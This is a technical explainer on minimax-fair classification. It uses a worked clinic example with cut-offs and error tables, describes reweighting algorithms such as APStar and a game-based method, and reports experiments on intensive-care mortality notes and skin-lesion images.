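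$$\tau_a = \frac{\mu_{a,0}\,\pi_a}{\mu_{a,0}\,\pi_a + \mu_{a,1}\,(1-\pi_a)},$$

where $\pi_a$ is the group's base rate. If the weights equal the group shares, this cut-off is 50%. If positives and negatives have equal weight, it equals the base rate. A lower cut-off amounts to treating a missed positive as costlier than a false alarm.

We can find the clinic's minimax classifier by starting with B, where lowering the cut-off reduces missed patients but increases false alarms. The larger of B's two error rates is therefore smallest when they are equal. By symmetry, this happens halfway between the two means, at a reading of 0.75, where both error rates are $1-\Phi(0.75) \approx 22.7\%$. On the standard model's scale, B's cut-off falls from 50% to 10%.

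No classifier can do better for the worst-off group. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) restates the classic result behind this, that the minimax rule is the best rule for the least favourable prior. This prior is the mix of classes for which the best classifier's average error is highest. Here, the mix consists entirely of patients from B, half of them sick. The lowest possible average error on it is 22.7%, so any classifier has an error of at least 22.7% on either the sick or the healthy patients in B.

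Patients from A do not appear in this mix, and A's cut-off is not fully determined. Any cut-off from 0.75 to 1.25 keeps both of A's error rates at or below 22.7%:

| Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | A, sick | A, healthy | B, sick | B, healthy | All of A | All of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 (standard) | 2.21 (standard) | 28.2% | 7.7% | 76.3% | 1.3% | 13.9% | 8.8% |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 14.2% | 22.7% |
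| 1.00 | 0.75 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 19.0% | 22.7% |

All three minimax rows are Pareto optimal, since moving A's cut-off in either direction lowers the error rate for one of A's groups, the sick or the healthy, and raises it for the other. Martinez and colleagues note that the minimax-fair classifier and its set of risks may not be unique. Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the solution with the lowest overall error, which here is a cut-off of 1.25. The lexicographic criterion, which then minimises the next-largest risks, would choose 1.00. A's standard cut-off of 1.42 is outside the range because it misses 28.2% of A's sick patients, so A's cut-off also has to change, though only slightly.

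The worst-group risk has fallen from 76.3% to 22.7%, but B's total error has risen from 8.8% to 22.7%. B's error is now higher than the 10% that would result from declaring everyone in B healthy, and well above 13.9%, the worst total error under standard training. A classifier that is minimax-fair for the four groups can therefore be far from minimax-fair for A and B.

### Do cut-offs work as well as retraining?

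A result by Hardt and colleagues supports the use of cut-offs more generally. They show that if a requirement depends only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the label and the prediction, the most accurate classifier that meets it needs only a person's attribute and ideal score. The ideal score is the true probability of a positive label given the features and the attribute. One such requirement is that no attribute-by-label group has an error above 22.7%.

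In practice the score is only an estimate. A simple model can also fit some groups better by fitting others worse, and then changing the weights alters its ranking of cases even when the attribute is visible. For equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues bound how much starting from an imperfect score can raise the expected loss. The increase is at most $2\sqrt{2}$ times the largest gap, across attribute-by-label groups, between the distributions of the imperfect and ideal scores.

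Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, a toolkit that chooses a separate cut-off for each attribute group, compared the two routes directly. They used XGBoost to predict income in a well-known census dataset, with groups that combined sex and the true label. On test data, they found:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% | 86.6% |
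| Minimax training | 77.9% | 84.1% |
| Standard training, then a cut-off for each sex | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Moving two cut-offs was enough to match minimax training and even beat it slightly. Delaney and colleagues chose the cut-offs on validation data that the model had not seen in training. The minimax model's worst-group accuracy was 85.2% on its training data, so it had overfitted somewhat. The slight advantage therefore probably doesn't mean that cut-offs are better in principle.

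### If the attribute is hidden, the ranking can change too

Suppose the clinic may no longer use the patients' group when it makes a prediction. The formula still applies, but now the terms for A and B stay mixed together. Let $v_{a,y} = \mu_{a,y}/p(a,y)$ be the factor by which the weight of a group exceeds its share of the population, and let $\eta(x)$ be the standard model's probability. Then

$$\frac{h^{\mu}(x)}{1-h^{\mu}(x)} = \frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} \cdot \frac{\sum_a v_{a,1}\,P(a \mid x, y=1)}{\sum_a v_{a,0}\,P(a \mid x, y=0)}.$$

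The last factor depends on how likely a sick or a healthy patient with these features is to come from each group. When the attribute is visible, those probabilities are 0 or 1, so the factor is the same for everyone in a group, but it can vary from patient to patient when the attribute is hidden.

With only one test reading, this does not change the ranking. A higher reading is a sign of disease in both groups, so the predicted probability rises with $x$ whatever the weights. A single cut-off of 0.75 for all patients produces the last row of the table above, so hiding the attribute does not raise the worst-group risk in this example.

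The ranking can change if the disease shows up differently in the two groups. Suppose the clinic has two tests, and healthy patients have readings that follow $N(0,1)$ on both. The disease raises the average reading by 2 on test 1 in group A, and by 1.5 on test 2 in group B. It has no other effect, the two readings are otherwise independent, and the base rates are as before. Now consider a patient with readings of 1.5 and 0, and another with readings of 0 and 1.75:

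| Weights | Patient with 1.5 on test 1 | Patient with 1.75 on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group shares (standard training) | 35% | 23% |
| Equal for all four groups | 60% | 70% |

Under standard training, the patient with the raised reading on test 1 has the higher predicted risk, mainly because sick patients from A are three times as common as sick patients from B. Weighting the four groups equally removes the effect of that difference and reverses the order. No single cut-off on the standard model's probability can do the same, because any cut-off that flags the other patient also flags the one with the raised reading on test 1. The developer has to retrain the model with the new weights, or estimate how likely each patient is to belong to each of the four groups and combine those probabilities with the new weights.

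Research on other fairness criteria has found the same pattern. The best classifier without any fairness requirement uses one cut-off on the probability of a positive label. According to *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), adding a requirement about a hidden attribute makes the cut-off vary with a person's features. For demographic parity, which asks for equal shares of positive decisions in each group, the correction depends on the probability that the person has the attribute. For equal opportunity, it depends on that probability among positive cases only. Menon and Williamson's rule for equal opportunity, as restated in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms* (2021), is to predict positive when

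$$\Big\{1 - \frac{\lambda}{\pi}\big(\bar\eta(x,1) - \bar c\big)\Big\}\,\eta(x) > c.$$

Here $\bar\eta(x,1)$ is the probability that a positive case with features $x$ has the attribute, $\pi$ is the base rate, $c$ and $\bar c$ are cost parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fairness requirement. The term in braces multiplies the standard probability by a factor that varies with $x$, much like the last factor in the formula for $h^\mu$.

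Later work extends these results. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives optimal classifiers for several parity measures when the attribute is available in training but not at prediction. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does the same for several attributes at once, and shows that training with penalties for errors that differ from person to person can give the same solution. Both papers use parity criteria, so their solutions generally differ from the minimax one, but hiding the attribute complicates all of these solutions in the same way.

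### When the group is the label itself

Martinez and colleagues also consider the case in which the groups are just the classes, with no protected attribute. The problem is then one of class imbalance: the classifier does badly on a rare class because the common ones dominate the average. For a label with several possible values, the formula becomes

$$h_k^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\frac{\mu_k}{p(k)}\,P(y=k \mid x)}{\sum_j \frac{\mu_j}{p(j)}\,P(y=j \mid x)}.$$

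The developer trains one ordinary model, multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed weight for that class and rescales the results to add up to 1. Trying new weights takes almost no computing time because the model isn't retrained. With two classes, changing the weights only moves a single cut-off and never changes the ranking of cases.

Giving every class equal weight seems the natural choice, but it does not always produce the minimax classifier. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, a study of how to discard training data without harming the worst-off class, work out a case with two equally common classes. One follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, the other a distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrower class and 12.1% of the wider one. The minimax cut-off,

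$$\hat t = \frac{\mu_0\sigma_1 + \mu_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ now stand for the class means and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ for the standard deviations, brings both errors to 9.1%. To obtain it by minimising average error, a developer has to give the wider class twice the weight of the narrower one. Vysogorets and colleagues achieve this by keeping more of the wider class's training examples. If the standard deviations are equal, as in the clinic, the formula gives the midpoint between the means, and equal weights do lead to a minimax solution.

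Grouping by label alone can also leave a gap between attribute groups. Suppose the clinic has one test, hides the attribute and protects only two groups, "sick" and "healthy". The minimax cut-off is then about 0.93, and both groups have an error of 17.7%. But the classifier misses 14% of sick patients in A and 28% in B. The average for the group "sick" mostly reflects A, because three-quarters of the sick patients come from there. Defining the groups by both label and attribute lowers the cut-off to 0.75 and the share of sick patients missed in B to 22.7%.

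### When the minimax solution also satisfies equalised odds

None of the minimax solutions in the table satisfies equalised odds, because either sick or healthy patients have different error rates in A and B. In A, a cut-off low enough to produce false alarms for 22.7% of healthy patients misses only 10.6% of sick ones.

Hardt and colleagues explain such cases with the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives that a classifier detects against its false positive rate as the cut-off moves. Two attribute groups can satisfy equalised odds with ordinary cut-offs only where their curves meet. The test works better in A, so A's curve is above B's everywhere except at the two ends, where the classifier flags nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues get around this by adding randomness. The clinic could use a cut-off of 1.00 in A, for an error rate of 15.9% among both sick and healthy, and then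 reverse about 10% of the predictions at random:

$$0.159 + 0.10 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.159) \approx 0.227.$$

All four groups now have an error of 22.7%. This classifier satisfies equalised odds, and its worst-group risk is still as low as possible. However, the random errors harm patients in A without helping anyone in B, so the classifier is not Pareto optimal and is not minimax-fair as Martinez and colleagues define it.

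Each attribute group $a$ has a cut-off at which its false negative and false positive rates equal the same value, $e_a$. In the clinic, $e_A$ is 15.9% and $e_B$ is 22.7%. If the attribute is visible, the lowest achievable worst-group risk is the largest $e_a$. A minimax-fair classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly when all the $e_a$ are equal, so that no attribute group has any slack. This condition does not depend on base rates. If the readings of B's sick patients also followed $N(2,1)$, the minimax-fair classifier would use a cut-off of 1.00 in both attribute groups and have an error of 15.9% in all four combinations of attribute and label, although the disease would still be three times as common in A.

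Equalised odds alone leads to a very different classifier. In the original clinic, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalised odds has a false positive rate of 4.7% in both groups and misses 57% of the sick in each. Its overall error is 15.1%, compared with 11.4% for standard training and 18.4% for the most accurate minimax solution. Standard training misses 76.3% of the sick in B and 28.2% of the sick in A, so under equalised odds the sick in B do better and the sick in A do much worse.

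### When the features say little about the label

The minimax solution depends on how well the test works. The following table shows what happens in B as the mean reading of its sick patients moves closer to that of the healthy, with the base rate fixed at 10%:

| Mean reading of the sick in B | Sick patients missed, standard | Total error in B, standard | Error for sick and healthy alike, minimax |
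|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 76.3% | 8.8% | 22.7% |
| 1.0 | 95.5% | 9.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 10.0% | 40.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

In the last row, the test carries no information, so every classifier flags the same share $q$ of the sick and of the healthy. Its error rate is $1-q$ on the sick and $q$ on the healthy, and the larger of the two is smallest when $q$ is one half. The minimax cut-off is therefore a reading of 0, which half of the sick and half of the healthy exceed. With the Brier score or cross-entropy, the minimax model gives every patient in B a 50% chance of disease. The standard model gives each of them the correct 10% chance and classifies them all as healthy.

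A useless test in B also weakens the protection for A. The worst-group risk then cannot fall below 50%, so any cut-off between 0 and 2 in A is minimax-fair. At a cut-off of 2, the classifier misses half of A's sick patients. Within this range, Diana and colleagues' tie-break would give A's standard cut-off of 1.42, and the lexicographic criterion would give 1.00.

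## How the minimax classifier is found

In the clinic, the minimax cut-offs followed from known distributions of test readings. Developers working with real data don't know these distributions, so they search for suitable group weights by trial and error. Most methods repeat the same loop:

1. Train a classifier to minimise a weighted average of the group risks, $\sum_g \mu_g r_g(h)$.
2. Measure each group's risk.
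3. Shift weight towards the groups that do badly.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the largest group risk no longer falls.

For any given classifier, the weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the worst-off group. The minimax objective is therefore the same as

$$\min_h \max_g r_g(h) = \min_h \max_{\mu} \sum_g \mu_g\, r_g(h).$$

Martinez and colleagues show that training with some fixed set of weights produces the minimax classifier if the model class and the risks are convex. A model class is convex if averaging the predictions of any two of its classifiers gives another classifier in the class. They count neural networks as convex in this sense, because a large enough network can approximate any function, but they don't count linear logistic regression. Without convexity, the loop still yields Pareto-optimal classifiers, but possibly not the minimax one.

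### Why the label can define the groups

Group membership affects only how much each training example counts. The classifier trained in step 1 minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_{g(i)}}{n_{g(i)}}\, \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where $g(i)$ is the group of person $i$. The label helps to set the weight in front of the loss, but the classifier's only input is $x_i$. New cases need no weights, so nobody has to know their group.

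In the hospital data, giving all eight groups equal weight makes each non-white patient under 55 who died count about 31 times as much as in standard training ($\tfrac{1}{8}$ divided by 0.004). Each white patient over 55 who survived counts about a fifth as much as in standard training.

### APStar

Martinez and colleagues' algorithm, APStar (Approximate Projection onto Star Sets), keeps a record of the lowest worst-group risk so far. After each round it marks every group whose risk is at or above that record, and moves some of the weight to the marked groups. With the setting used in their experiments ($\alpha = 0.5$), the update is

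$$\mu_g \;\leftarrow\; \frac{K}{K+1}\,\mu_g + \frac{1}{K+1}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{1}[g \text{ is marked}]}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of marked groups and $K$ is a counter that starts at 1 and rises by 1 each round. The first update moves half of the weight, the second a third and the third a quarter. When a round beats the record, APStar saves the classifier and cuts $K$ back to a preset maximum if it has risen above it, which keeps the steps from becoming too small.

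The table shows these updates applied to the clinic, with the attribute visible, 0-1 loss and a maximum for $K$ that never takes effect. The weights start at the group shares. Martinez and colleagues start from equal weights, but in this version of the clinic those are already the minimax weights.

| Update | Weights: A sick, A healthy, B sick, B healthy | A, sick | A, healthy | B, sick | B, healthy |
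|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15%, 35%, 5%, 45% | 28.2% | 7.7% | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 7.5%, 17.5%, 52.5%, 22.5% | 28.2% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 5%, 11.7%, 35%, 48.3% | 28.2% | 7.7% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 3.8%, 8.8%, 51.3%, 36.3% | 28.2% | 7.7% | 16.3% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 3%, 7%, 41%, 49% | 28.2% | 7.7% | 26.4% | 19.2% |

The first update moves half of all the weight to the sick patients in B. This overshoots, and the classifier now raises false alarms for 42.7% of B's healthy patients. The largest risk has still fallen from 76.3%, so the second update starts from there and moves a third of the weight to the healthy patients in B. This lowers the largest risk to 29.6%, and the third update fails to lower it further. After the fourth, the sick patients in A have the largest risk. Their risk has not changed because every update so far has scaled A's two weights by the same factor. Two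 more updates bring the largest risk down to 26.4%, and the lowest possible value is 22.7%.

This rule tends to work because moving weight to a group never raises that group's risk. Also, if all the weight is on the marked groups, at least one of them must have a risk below the record, unless the record is already the minimax value. The algorithm searches for weights that bring every group's risk below the record at once.

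Martinez and colleagues observed convergence but did not prove it. In simulations with three groups, APStar always found weights that improved on the best result so far, and it needed fewer rounds than random search or an older method that updates the weights by multiplication. The steps shrink towards zero when rounds keep failing to improve the result, but the researchers could not rule out that the weights cycle in unusual cases, and they call for a proof or a counterexample.

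### Retraining or reweighting

Step 1 can take a lot of computation. Joint estimation, as Martinez and colleagues call it, requires training a network again each time the weights change, and they allowed at most 20 rounds. APStar measures the group risks on validation data to limit overfitting.

Plug-in estimation avoids the retraining. The developer first estimates the label probabilities within each group, $p(y \mid x, g)$, and the probability of belonging to each group, $p(g \mid x)$. The closed-form classifier from the previous section then becomes

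$$h^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_g \frac{\mu_g}{p(g)}\, p(g \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, g)}{\sum_g \frac{\mu_g}{p(g)}\, p(g \mid x)}.$$

New weights require only arithmetic on stored probabilities, so Martinez and colleagues could allow 500 rounds. But this approach normally needs one model per group plus one for group membership, and each group's model learns only from that group's data. In their simulations, joint estimation did better when the groups had the same label probabilities given the features, especially with little data. When those probabilities differed, neither approach was clearly better.

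If the group is the label, $p(g \mid x)$ is the ordinary prediction, so one standard model is enough, as in the previous section. Suppose the model gives a patient a 20% chance of dying, in a hospital where 11.4% of patients die. Weighting the dead and the survivors equally multiplies the patient's odds of 0.25 by $0.886/0.114 \approx 7.8$, which raises the prediction to 66%. Groups that combine an attribute with the label also need only one model, but it has to predict the combination, such as "non-white and died".

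### A game with a guarantee

Diana and colleagues replaced APStar's update with one whose convergence they could prove. They describe the loop as a game between two players. In each round $t$, the "learner" picks the classifier with the lowest weighted risk, and the "regulator" then multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_t r_g(h_t))$. The step size $\eta_t$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

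In the clinic, with a step size of 1, the first update multiplies the weight of the sick patients in B by $e^{0.763} \approx 2.1$ and the weight of the healthy patients in B by about 1.01. After rescaling, the sick patients in B have 9.4% of the weight, compared with 52.5% after APStar's first update.

With $G$ groups and losses between 0 and 1, the average result of the game is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax value $v$ after $T = \ln G/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. The argument, with weights $\mu_g^t$ that add up to 1 in each round, is

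$$\max_g \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_g(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_g \mu_g^t\, r_g(h_t) + \varepsilon \;\le\; v + \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because exponential updates are known to do nearly as well, over many rounds, as putting all the weight on the single worst group from the start. The right-hand inequality holds because each $h_t$ has the lowest weighted risk for its weights. That risk is therefore no higher than the minimax classifier's, which is at most $v$.

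For four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 6,900 rounds. Singh and colleagues limited neural networks to 200 rounds, for which the formula guarantees only $\varepsilon \approx 0.06$. This may partly explain why standard training sometimes beat minimax training in their tests.

The guarantee covers the average over all rounds, so the program picks one of the $T$ classifiers at random for each new case. This random mixture can have a much lower worst-group error than any of its members. If every patient's record is identical, for example, a single yes-or-no classifier must call everyone sick or everyone healthy, so its error is 100% on either the healthy patients or the sick ones. A mixture that gives each answer half of the time has an error of 50% on both groups. However, two patients with the same record can then get different answers by chance. With a convex loss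 such as the Brier score, a developer can average the predicted probabilities instead, and no group's risk will be higher than under the mixture.

The proof also assumes the learner finds the best classifier in every round. This is realistic for linear regression but not for 0-1 loss, which no efficient method can minimise exactly in general. Diana and colleagues therefore train classifiers on a substitute loss such as cross-entropy, and call the algorithm a "principled heuristic" when the assumption fails.

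They criticise APStar for lacking a convergence analysis and for relying on knowledge of the underlying distributions. The second criticism applies to plug-in estimation, but joint estimation needs only the measured group risks.

### Limiting false positives or false negatives

Classifying everyone as positive minimises the worst false negative rate. The game leads to this solution because negative cases, which belong to no group, have no weight in training.

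Diana and colleagues avoid this with a relaxed version of the algorithm, which minimises the overall error while keeping each group's rate below a limit $\gamma$. For false positive rates, every training example keeps a basic weight of $1/n$, so errors on positive examples always count. Each of the $n_a^0$ examples in attribute group $a$ whose true label is negative gets an extra weight of $\lambda_a/n_a^0$. After each round, $\lambda_a$ rises if the group's false positive rate is above $\gamma$ and falls if it is below, but never goes under zero.

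One experiment tested this method on arrest records from Broward County, Florida, where a false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend. Minimising the overall error gave a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. Limiting that rate to 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and limiting it to zero gave 44%.

The relaxed version can also limit total group error. Setting $\gamma$ to the minimax value selects the minimax solution with the lowest overall error, and raising it further shows the trade-off between overall error and worst-group error. However, the proven bound on the number of rounds is much larger, at about 17 million for four groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, compared with about 280 for the basic game.

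### Balanced training as a first step

Balanced training gives every group equal weight and stops there. Since Martinez and colleagues start joint estimation from equal weights, it amounts to the first round of their loop. It is cheap and often achieves much of the improvement, as in the clinic with one test and a hidden attribute:

| Training | Cut-off for everyone | A, sick | B, sick | Healthy (A or B) |
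|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.69 | 37.8% | 57.5% | 4.6% |
| Balanced | 0.88 | 13.1% | 26.7% | 19.0% |
| Minimax | 0.75 | 10.6% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

Equal weights correct for the sizes of the groups but not for how hard they are to predict. Here, balanced training gives a quarter of the weight to the sick patients in A, whose outcomes are already predicted well. The minimax solution puts half the weight on the sick patients in B, half on the healthy patients and none on the sick patients in A. In general, a group whose risk is below the maximum gets no weight at the minimax solution, because lowering its risk further would not lower the maximum.

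Groups can need different weights to end up with the same risk. Martinez and colleagues found this in a simulation of three equally common groups, one of which was noisier than the others.

When a group's weight is zero, nothing in the training protects that group from needless errors. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) therefore keep every weight above a small minimum in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*. They prove that their algorithm converges, and it works when the data are spread over several hospitals that cannot share them.

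### Choosing among several minimax solutions

Giving every group a minimum weight prevents needlessly high risks, but it does not determine how to treat the groups that are better off than the worst one. The lexicographic criterion specifies this by minimising the largest risk first, then the second-largest, and so on.

Estimation error makes this criterion harder to apply than it looks, as *Lexicographically Fair Learning* shows with two classifiers and three groups:

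| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | $0.5 + 2\alpha$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half of each | $0.5 + \alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only $h_1$ is exactly minimax, however small $\alpha$ is, so the lexicographic solution has risks of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the developer overestimates the minimax value by $\alpha$, the mixture also becomes acceptable. Its second-largest risk is lower, so it becomes the lexicographic solution, and the smallest risk jumps from 0 to 0.25. The paper therefore defines approximate fairness to allow for such errors.

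A limit on the second-largest risk alone is also awkward to optimise because it is not convex. The paper instead limits sums of risks, so that no group's risk may exceed $\gamma_1$, no pair's total may exceed $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, and so on. There are exponentially many such limits, but the algorithm can find the one most likely to be broken by sorting the groups by risk and adding up the largest risks.

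A simpler method is to minimise $\sum_g \exp(c\, r_g)$ for a large constant $c$. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, prove that the minimiser approaches the lexicographic solution as $c$ grows, provided the set of achievable risks does not have the instability just described. The two largest risks approach their targets quickly, but the others can take arbitrarily long.

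### Cheaper and steadier updates

Delaney and colleagues report that existing minimax methods reach indistinguishable accuracy and differ only in speed. One way to save time is to adjust the model slightly in each round instead of retraining it. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) do this by drawing one example from the group that is currently worst off and taking one gradient step on it. Group DRO, the neural-network version of the scheme, also alternates small changes to the group weights and to the model.

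*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) applies a similar idea to data collection, choosing which groups to sample within a limited budget. With attribute-by-label groups, this works only when outcomes are already recorded. For example, a hospital cannot enrol new patients according to whether they will die, so it would have to sample from the records of past patients.

Small alternating steps can fail to settle. If the weights shift towards the sick, the model starts to flag too many people, the weights shift back, and the cycle may repeat without shrinking. Averaging over the rounds is one solution. Another is the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to take the real step from the starting point. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026), in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational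 Inequalities*, developed versions that choose their own step sizes and whose final classifier converges, so no mixture is needed. They tested them on Diana and colleagues' minimax problem with simulated data, among other tasks. The gains over earlier methods were largest on problems like this one, where the gradients can grow without limit. But the theory requires a loss convex in the model's parameters, which excludes neural networks.

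Other recent work deals with networks. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) includes Group DRO among its applications. *DAMA* (2025) trains a network across 20 machines to classify images of clothing, with the ten classes as the groups. Its objective subtracts $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\sum_g \mu_g^2$ from the weighted risk, which discourages uneven weights. A very large $\rho$ would make this balanced training, but *DAMA* uses $\rho = 0.001$, which keeps it close to minimax.

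Two further variants change the objective. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) makes each training example harder before computing the group risks, to guard against unrepresentative group data. *Maximin Relative Improvement* first trains a separate predictor for each group to estimate that group's lowest possible risk, $r_g^*$. Attribute-by-label groups don't need this step because $r_g^*$ is zero for every group, so the relative improvement reduces to $1 - r_g(h)/r_g^0$. Maximising the smallest of these values is ordinary minimax training with each group's risk divided by its reference risk, $r_g^0$.

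## Experiments on hospital, skin-lesion, income and credit data

Martinez and colleagues tested minimax training on four datasets. The groups depended on the true label for the hospital notes and skin-lesion images, but only on sex or ethnicity for the income and credit records. Minimax training raised worst-group accuracy by more than fifty percentage points on the hospital notes and by about half a point on the income records. The figures below are averages over five splits of each dataset into training, validation and test data, and "±" gives the standard deviation across the splits.

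### Deaths in intensive care

The intensive-care notes described earlier come from a public database called MIMIC-III, and the eight groups combine age, ethnicity and outcome. Besides the poor results of standard training for patients who died, Martinez and colleagues had another reason to include the outcome: asking for similar risks on both outcomes makes up for the rarity of deaths. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units on the Brier score:

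| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of the eight group accuracies | Worst-group Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 19.0% | 61.9% | 1.05 |
| Balanced | 79.4% | 66.8% | 77.5% | 0.42 |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 0.35 |

Most of the gain in worst-group accuracy comes from giving the eight groups equal weight, which adds 47.8 of the total 53.6 points (89%). This balancing also accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in average accuracy. Searching for better weights adds another 5.8 points, which is more than the variation between splits (about 2 points). Results are similar when training on cross-entropy, where worst-group accuracy is about 21% with standard training, 67% with equal weights and 71% with searched weights.

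The Brier scores show that minimax training did more than move a few patients across the 50% cut-off. A model that gave each group member's true outcome a probability of 28% would score 1.05. The score of 0.35 after minimax training corresponds to a probability of 58%.

### Outcome matters far more than age or ethnicity

A detailed breakdown appears in an earlier workshop paper by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, which used the same kind of notes and the same network design. The algorithm was different. It looked for the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest gap between groups, by minimising

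$$\sum_g \Big( r_g(h) + \mu_g \big[\max(0,\; r_g(h) - c)\big]^2 \Big),$$

where $c$ lies below the lowest group risk. After each round, the algorithm raised $\mu_g$ for the group with the highest risk. With more than two groups, this need not be the minimax classifier, but here the results were close to those of 2020, with an average accuracy of 75.7%.

| Group | Share of patients | Standard | Balanced | Smallest gap |
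|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, non-white | 5.7% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Survived, under 55, white | 13.3% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Survived, over 55, non-white | 12.9% | 97.5% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Survived, over 55, white | 56.7% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 74.6% |
| Died, under 55, non-white | 0.4% | 23.4% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| Died, under 55, white | 0.9% | 32.6% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Died, over 55, non-white | 1.8% | 21.4% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
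| Died, over 55, white | 8.3% | 23.4% | 67.4% | 72.5% |

After standard training, the model's accuracy differs by 66 to 76 points between patients who survived and patients who died, within the same age group and ethnicity. Among patients with the same outcome, accuracy differs by at most about 9 points depending on age or ethnicity. Even the 9-point gap between white and non-white patients under 55 who died may be chance, because accuracy for the non-white patients varied by ±9.4 points between splits.

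Merging survivors with the dead, in proportion to their numbers, shows how the same standard model would look with attribute-only groups:

| Group | Death rate | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 55, non-white | 6.6% | 94.1% |
| Under 55, white | 6.3% | 94.6% |
| Over 55, non-white | 12.2% | 88.2% |
| Over 55, white | 12.8% | 88.4% |

The ethnic gap is now at most half a point. The age gap is about six points and follows the death rate, as expected of a model that misses most deaths. This model's worst-group accuracy is 88% when groups are defined by age and ethnicity, but 21% when they are also defined by outcome. The classifier with the smallest gap across the eight groups is less accurate than the standard one for all four age-and-ethnicity groups, with accuracies between 72% and 83%.

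The table of eight groups also shows why equal weights are not quite enough. Balanced training still correctly classifies only about 67% of patients over 55 who died, but 86% of survivors under 55. The 2019 algorithm raised accuracy for the older patients who died to about 73%, mainly by lowering it for older survivors. Accuracy was then 71% to 75% for older patients of both outcomes and 79% to 83% for younger patients. Like group B in the clinic example, the older patients have outcomes that are harder to predict, so they determine how high the worst-off group's accuracy can be.

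### Comparison with other fairness methods

Martinez and colleagues also compared minimax training with four earlier fairness methods. Three of them change the training or its inputs. Zafar and colleagues limit the covariance between the protected attribute and the signed distance from the classifier's decision boundary, Kamishima and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness to logistic regression, and Feldman and colleagues transform each feature so that it has the same distribution in every group. On the hospital data, these three methods had worst-group accuracies of 32.0%, 25.1% and 28.7% respectively, compared with 19.0% for standard training.

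These figures are weak evidence of the methods' quality. Zafar's and Kamishima's methods received only age and ethnicity as protected attributes, without the outcome, so the gaps they worked on were already small. Zafar's method makes decisions less dependent on the protected attribute, so including the outcome would have pushed the classifier towards predictions that don't depend on the outcome, which are useless. All three methods were also linear models that used features the standard network had already learned. Balanced training is a better comparison because it used the same eight groups and the same network.

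The fourth method, Hardt and colleagues' randomised correction, evens out the results of a finished classifier. It too worked without the outcome, because it needs to know each person's group at the time of use, when the outcome is still unknown. Applied to the minimax classifier, it narrowed the largest gap between the eight groups from 17.1 to 11.4 points. Worst-group accuracy stayed about the same (72.0%), but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, so the gap narrowed mostly because predictions got worse for the groups with higher accuracy. Applying the correction to the balanced classifier instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 65.6%, so a developer who wants smaller gaps does better to start from the minimax classifier.

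### Skin lesions

The HAM10000 dataset contains over 10,000 magnified images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses. Ordinary moles make up 67% of the images and dermatofibromas, a benign growth, only 1.1%. After standard training, Martinez and colleagues found no significant discrimination by age or race. They therefore used the diagnosis as both the label and the group. This let them search for the minimax weights without retraining their image network. The Brier scores were:

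| Diagnosis | Share of images | Standard | Balanced | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (melanocytic nevus) | 67% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Melanoma | 11.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Benign keratosis | 11% | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5.1% | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 3.3% | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
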